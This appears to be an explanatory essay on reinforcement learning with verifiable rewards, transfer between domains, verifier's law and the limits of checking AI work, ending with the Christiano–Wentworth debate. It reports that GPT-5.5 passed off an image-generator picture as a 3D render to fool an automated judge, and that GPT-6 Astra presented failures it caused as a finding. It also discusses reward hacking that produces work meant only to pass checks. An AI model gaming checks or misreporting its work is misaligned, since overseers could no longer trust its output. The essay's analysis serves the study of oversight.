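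*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. If a model gets a problem right in one of eight training attempts, and its true success rate is 1/8, the chance that it fails 256 times in a row is (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion. More practice on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions that the model tries.

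In their experiment, the model went through the training problems 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number went the other way. When the team trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. (GRPO gets no update from such a group, so this needs a method that still penalises wrong attempts when all of them fail.)

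Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts, on average, has a 60% chance of failing all 256, so some of the apparently new abilities may only have been rare.

Models seem able to combine familiar steps in new ways. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% for one trained without the pairs. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than those in their training.

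Training a model to invent a new approach appears harder. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved separate mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where the problems required a different strategy.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They first taught a small network to recognise handwritten digits, some much more common than others, and then rewarded it for correct labels. Extra practice on the rare digits raised pass@k at first, but pass@k later fell because the network was forgetting the common ones. They report a similar trade-off in language models, where hard problems add the most new solutions but prolonged practice on them damages performance on easy ones. In mathematics, where a model already solves many problems, these losses can hide the gains, but the model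 has less to forget in an unfamiliar domain.

The survey describes a current consensus that RLVR sharpens what a model already does well and may enable new behaviour near the limit of its ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a more limited conclusion, that training changes a model's final outputs rather than its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that losing rare solutions matters most for systems that make many attempts and use a checker to pick one. It matters less to someone asking for legal advice, who usually gets a single answer.

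### What predicts transfer?

Transfer seems to depend heavily on the model's pre-training data. Cheng and colleagues suspect that mathematics, programming and science benefit from training in other domains because they are so common in pre-training data, but they didn't vary that data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that did. Reinforcement learning produced no transfer to a context missing from the pre-training data, but the model could transfer its skills when that context made up as little as 1% of the data.

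In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) found in all 40 comparisons that training examples with the same method as the target problems helped more than examples from the same subject. They trained models on worked solutions in subjects such as number theory and geometry. Some solutions in each subject used the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, two must share a hole), and others counted the cases to exclude. The models learned by imitating these solutions, so the result may not hold for reinforcement learning.

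Ways of working with tools can also transfer to other subjects and tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a model that learned to run code while solving mathematics problems and then improved on questions in physics, biology, business and philosophy. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model trained to predict how a computer would respond to typed commands improved by 14.2 points on that task and by 11.8 on predicting search results. The developers attribute this to general knowledge of how software behaves, but the gains appeared within ten training steps, so the model may partly have been learning the format of the predictions.

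Transfer between domains is stronger in some directions than in others. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on mathematics improved other domains the most, but mathematics was the hardest domain to improve by training on others. General reasoning was the easiest to improve this way and gained from training on every other domain. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training on other domains affected mathematics and science more than it affected logic and puzzles.

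In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the similarity between training prompts and open-ended requests best predicted how well models handled those requests. With the same reward model throughout, the AlpacaEval score was 34.3% after training on mathematics prompts, 54.0% after an equal mix of mathematics and conversation, and 61.2% after conversation alone. Models are already trained on a lot of text about medicine and law, so training on mathematics may well improve how they reason from stated facts in those fields. It offers much less practice at identifying missing facts or deciding which witness to believe.

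## Are AI systems more reliable where outcomes can be checked?

If skills learned on checkable tasks carry over only partly to other tasks, AI systems should be more reliable on the checkable ones. Whether they are depends partly on what "reliable" means.

The simplest measure is average success, the share of all attempts that succeed. Consistency is whether a system succeeds every time it attempts the same task. Suppose two systems each succeed in 80% of attempts. System A always solves eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two, while System B has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

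| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved on all five attempts | 80% | 33% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five attempts | 80% | 99.97% |

Someone who can't check the answers may prefer System A, since they can learn which tasks to trust it with, but someone with a good checker would prefer System B.

Some companies now report how consistently their models answer correctly. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says its new model answered 62.5% of the questions in one test correctly on all five attempts. The test involves finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. The model's average accuracy across the five attempts could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five.

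Neither measure shows how a system behaves in unfamiliar cases. The driving policies trained on a map of Tartu scored over 93 in one simulator and under 30 in another, and the first score did not predict the second.

### Small error rates over many steps

Long tasks need very high reliability at each step. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the result, then

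chance of completing the task = p^n

If an AI system has a 99% chance of succeeding at each step of a 100-step task, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing every step is 0.99^100, or about 37%. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) puts the chance at only 0.6% with 95% success per step. With 99.9% success per step, it would be 90%.

A person can limit the damage by checking the work at intervals. To keep an 80% chance that each stretch is free of errors, they would have to check every 22 steps if the agent's success rate per step is 99%, and every 223 steps if it is 99.9%. Liang cites Karpathy's view that each extra nine takes about as much engineering effort as the one before, but each extra nine lets the agent work about ten times longer between checks.

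The formula can underestimate how many tasks an agent completes, because real errors tend to cluster. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes in each of the hardest 5% of tasks and none in the rest. Its success rate per step is still 99%, but it completes 95% of the tasks.

Agents can also notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent catches and fixes 80% of its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. Catching errors is easier in domains with automatic checks. A coding agent gets an error message when its program crashes, but an agent drafting a legal memo gets no signal when it misreads a statute. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) shows mathematically that a perfect checker can stop errors from building up in a model's output if it corrects them at intervals.

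METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* points out that the horizon is much shorter if a higher success rate is required. If the risk of a ruinous mistake were the same every minute, a model with a ten-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about three hours at 80%, and under nine minutes at 99%.

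### Testing verifier's law

Much recent AI progress fits verifier's law, Wei's rule that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to check. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* reports that SWE-bench scores rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in one year. The post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* mentions an AI system that moved Bun, a large software tool, to another programming language in a week. The post also gives the standard explanation, that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works best where good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart.

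Majumdar offers a theoretical reason to expect lower reliability where outcomes can't be checked. Every task has a *reliability ceiling*, the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the question removes. Suppose a collision case has four equally likely verdicts, and the case file narrows them to two equally defensible ones. The uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1, so the ceiling is 50%. A witness statement could raise the ceiling if the remaining doubt is about a fact, but more information wouldn't help if two lawyers would still disagree about what "giving way" means.

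Majumdar also compared the top scores on different kinds of benchmark. Similar scores among the leading models suggest that they are near a limit. On every mathematics benchmark where the leading models had similar scores, the top score was close to perfect. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and the leading models had similar scores on nearly all of those too.

This may reflect the measurement as much as the models. The ceiling depends on which outputs count as equivalent. For code, Majumdar treats all programs that pass the same tests as equivalent, which raises the ceiling to 100%. If readers would be happy with any of a thousand different stories, the same reasoning would raise the ceiling for writing too. Writing scores could also level off because graders disagree.

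The rapid progress on checkable tasks has other explanations. AI companies have invested heavily in coding, which they can both sell and use. Code and mathematics are common in the text that models learn from. Popular benchmarks also leave out most tasks that are hard to check, as Wei acknowledges. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* compares this with searching under a streetlight.

Greater investment and more data may themselves result from checkability. A company may spend more on coding because it can measure the improvement, and a test suite lets it generate more training data. But if investment and data matter independently of checkability, a company that spent as much on legal work could make faster progress there than verifier's law suggests.

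AI systems can also be unreliable at tasks that are easy to check. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but that those for using a computer visually are 40 to 100 times shorter. A program can often check these computer tasks, but models do badly at them partly because they have trouble seeing what is on the screen. Making coffee is also easy to check, but METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for doing it in the real world at only about two minutes.

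Ben Snodin tested the idea more directly in *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*. He had GPT-5.4 rate METR's tasks on about 25 features, including whether an agent could easily check its own score as it worked. He then checked whether four models did better on tasks with these features than task length would predict.

He found very little. The three features he had picked in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the opposite direction from what he expected. Among the other features, the only significant one was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, and it was barely significant, on only one of his measures.

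However, a program can grade every task in METR's collection, so Snodin was comparing checkable tasks with one another. His result can't rule out a large difference between checkable tasks and tasks that no program can grade. He still thinks models are much better at some kinds of task than others, and his best guess is that they do well when a task resembles their training or lets them improve a score in small steps.

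### Messy tasks

METR tried to measure how far its tasks differ from real work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) lists 16 factors that make a task "messy", such as being novel or having limited resources. According to figures quoted in *The length of horizons*, METR's tasks had 3.2 of these factors on average and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have nine to 15.

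Models did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model in the paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half. But performance improved at a similar pace on messy and clean tasks. Those models are now old, and the result may not extend to work as messy as research.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against applying its time horizons to whole jobs, which usually involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score. It likens a model with an eight-hour horizon to a new hire or an outside contractor, who can do less in eight hours than someone who knows the job.

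The post *benchmarking real work*, from May 2026, argues that time horizons are too optimistic because tasks that are hard to grade rarely get into a benchmark. Its companion, *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, explains that leaving these tasks out wouldn't matter if length alone determined difficulty, since any two-hour task could then stand in for any other. But if a model completed 80% of clean two-hour tasks and 40% of fuzzy ones, it would score 76% on a benchmark where 90% of the tasks are clean and succeed 60% of the time in a job where half of them are.

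The proposed solution is to collect tasks from people's normal work. An engineer saves the state of a project, writes down roughly what they intend to do, and then does it. Afterwards, an AI system turns the notes into a full task description and a list of criteria for grading the result. Another AI agent then attempts the task from the saved starting point. The engineer can grade this attempt quickly because they have just solved the same problem. The target is for grading to take about 5% as long as the task did, or half an hour for ten hours of work. Strategy documents and exploratory research would still be hard to grade this way.

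### Paid work and office work

OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of work. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes its 1,320 tasks, which come from 44 occupations and include writing a legal brief and a nursing care plan. Experts compare the models' work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

In the first GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 nearly matched the professionals. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that the models did best when the instructions contained everything they needed, and less well when they had to work out what a client wanted. OpenAI has since moved to an internal successor, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, but this is OpenAI's own figure and doesn't show how either model compares with a person.

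Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI systems that improve on such benchmarks to become more useful in practice. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that AI could do the whole job.

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a test with a stricter standard. Its 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. People judge whether a client would accept the AI's work by comparing it with the professional's. When the test came out in 2025, the best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

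That is a sixfold rise in less than a year on work that only people can judge properly, so progress isn't confined to tasks with automatic checks. Some of it may come from better software around the models, including a second agent that reviews the work and asks for changes. The level is still low. Projects that take people longer don't seem to be harder for AI, so METR's method doesn't work here. Models can finish some digital art in minutes but can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Taste matters more in art than in transcription, so a simple version of verifier's law would suggest the opposite result.

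The researchers also built an automated judge, an AI agent that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. They set its threshold using four earlier models and then tried it on two newer ones:

| Model | Projects that people accepted | Projects that the automated judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

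The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overestimated the new ones. In one project, which was to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and, instead of rendering it, used an image generator to make an attractive picture. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which current agents do poorly. Like Wayve's Lingo-Judge, this judge was accurate on the kind of work it was tuned on but failed on unfamiliar work.

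In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks done by Epoch AI's staff and scored the results against the criteria they would use for an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks like data analysis than on open-ended ones that called for judgement. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

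A task that looks checkable can depend on judgement. In an experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Every number in the report could have been correct, and a program that checked the arithmetic would have passed it.

The researchers had removed one chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. This lowered the average, so the 65% slightly understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees in a later round.

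These results suggest that AI is less reliable on open-ended work, but they can't isolate the effect of checkability because the open-ended tasks also tend to be longer, need more background knowledge and involve more kinds of software. A cleaner test would compare tasks that were equally common in the training data, had received equal investment and differed only in how easy they were to check.

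### Checking before use

A system doesn't have to be reliable if someone can test each output before relying on it. Suppose an AI writes a correct Lean proof in 20% of its attempts. Lean rejects the others, so a mathematician needs five attempts on average and never uses an invalid proof. By contrast, if an AI gives good medical advice 95% of the time and patients can't tell when it is wrong, one in 20 will get bad advice.

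A check during training and a check before use are separate things, and a domain can have one without the other:

| | Easy to check before use | Hard to check before use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check in training** | A Lean proof, or code with good tests | Driving |
| **Hard to check in training** | A logo that one client has to like | Legal strategy |

Simulation provides excellent checks on driving, but nobody can try out a turn on a real road before the car makes it. The car's software can reject a path that crosses a pedestrian's, but only if it has detected the pedestrian and predicted her movements correctly, so the driving policy itself has to be reliable. With logos, by contrast, it would be expensive to have a client judge thousands of attempts during training, but the client can easily reject a bad one before paying for it.

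Checking an AI system's output before using it protects people only if producing the output is harmless. A coding agent might delete important files while writing a program that later fails its tests. The check also has to cover what matters to the user. Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

### When checking becomes the bottleneck

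If AI keeps getting cheaper and checking its work doesn't, people will spend more of their time checking. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu build an economic model around this idea in "Some Simple Economics of AGI", which Murray describes. They argue that AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge, so how much of it people can verify will limit the economy's gains.

Suppose an analyst takes ten hours to write a report and a colleague takes two hours to check it. In 40 hours of combined work, they can produce about 3.3 checked reports. If AI writes the reports instantly, they can check 20 in the same time, which is six times as many. A faster AI won't raise this number, so they can only produce more by checking faster or skipping some checks.

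Catalini and his co-authors worry that competition will push firms to skip verification. Unverified work would then spread through the economy as if it were sound, and output would rise faster than its real value. Something like this already happens on a small scale. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey in which 40% of 1,150 US workers said that in the past month they had received low-quality AI work that they or a colleague had to redo.

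The economists call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut", because two systems with the same assumptions can make the same mistakes. They also fear a shortage of people who can check the work, because junior staff learn to spot errors partly by doing routine tasks, and AI is taking over many of those.

The paper's evidence for a widening gap is weaker than its argument. It cites the rise in SWE-bench scores, but a test suite checks those programs in minutes, so the rise shows faster production in a field where some of the checking is already quick. If developers can build good checks for other kinds of work, checking will become less of a bottleneck there too.

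Liang estimates how much difference automatic checking could make. In one version of his model, 30% of the decisions in a project are new to the agent, and describing one of these to the agent takes a person one unit of effort. Human effort then averages 0.37 units per decision with no automatic check and 0.08 with a perfect one. These numbers rest on assumptions rather than measurements, but they illustrate that some human work remains even with a perfect checker, because someone still has to say what they want.

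### What training on measurable goals leaves out

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a longer-term version of the problem in his 2019 essay "What Failure Looks Like". Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. For example, a campaign can test thousands of messages to find which ones persuade voters. It can't use the same method to help a voter judge which candidate would be better for the country, because nobody can quickly measure whether she got it right.

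Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap because it is so good at finding ways to improve a measurement. Companies and governments might reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, or raise how satisfied people say they are instead of improving their lives. At first, people would notice the difference and improve the measurements. But this would get harder as the systems became more capable and the economy more complicated, and people could gradually lose their ability to steer society towards what they care about, even if no single system failed dramatically.

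The rubric experiments in which scores rose while answers got worse are a small-scale example of the same process. They don't show that society as a whole would fail to correct such problems, because correcting them depends as much on institutions as on training methods. Researchers noticed the falling quality, but they had a better judge to compare with.

### Is checking easier than doing?

How safely people can delegate work they couldn't do themselves depends partly on how hard the work is to check. Christiano thinks checking is usually easier than doing, and he expects AI to help make other AI systems safe. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks people who delegate work often get results with faults they don't know how to look for.

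Wentworth believes that if he picked an object in his house at random, such as a keyboard or a chair, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it was worse than it should be in ways he hadn't noticed. A badly positioned screen may make someone's neck sore for years before they find the cause. Since buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

This shows that checking can be difficult, but not that it's harder than doing. Finding out whether a chair is comfortable is still much easier than building one. But that is little help to a buyer who doesn't notice a fault.

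Wentworth also gives an example in which checking is harder. It's easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will. Christiano replies that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. If someone asks for a program that stops and can't tell whether the one they get does, they can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Similarly, someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring one that is barely tall enough.

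Wentworth thinks this works less well when something is trying to get past the check. An opponent can look for work that seems obviously right to the person checking it but isn't. Reward hacking in training creates similar pressure toward such work, even if no one intends it.

Christiano proposes having AI help with the checking. It's very hard to tell whether a large program has a security flaw, but if an AI points to one, a programmer can usually confirm it. But confirming one flaw doesn't show that there are no others. Wentworth adds that people would rarely notice flaws that are too subtle to confirm, so the lack of known examples isn't strong evidence that such flaws are rare.

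Christiano and Wentworth may both be right about different kinds of work. Christiano's approach suits tasks where the person can reject anything unclear and ask for evidence they can follow. It is less useful when every available answer is uncertain, as with a plan whose effects will take decades to appear. Wentworth's concern doesn't depend on most things being hard to check. If an AI system's safety depends on a property nobody can check, being able to check everything else won't be enough.

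Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers seems relevant because these AI agents do research on making AI safer, which is the work Christiano hopes to delegate. The agents worked towards measurable targets, so success is evidence that AI can do safety research when it has a score to improve. Verifier's law would predict this, and Wentworth could accept it. Such success is much weaker evidence about whether people could recognise good research without a score.

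GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment at Epoch AI showed that even a project with a measurable target involves choices the score may not capture, such as which results to trust and how to explain them. A more informative study would hide the score from both the agents and the people supervising them. The supervisors would judge the research by reading it, and the researchers running the study would then use the scores to check how often the supervisors were right.
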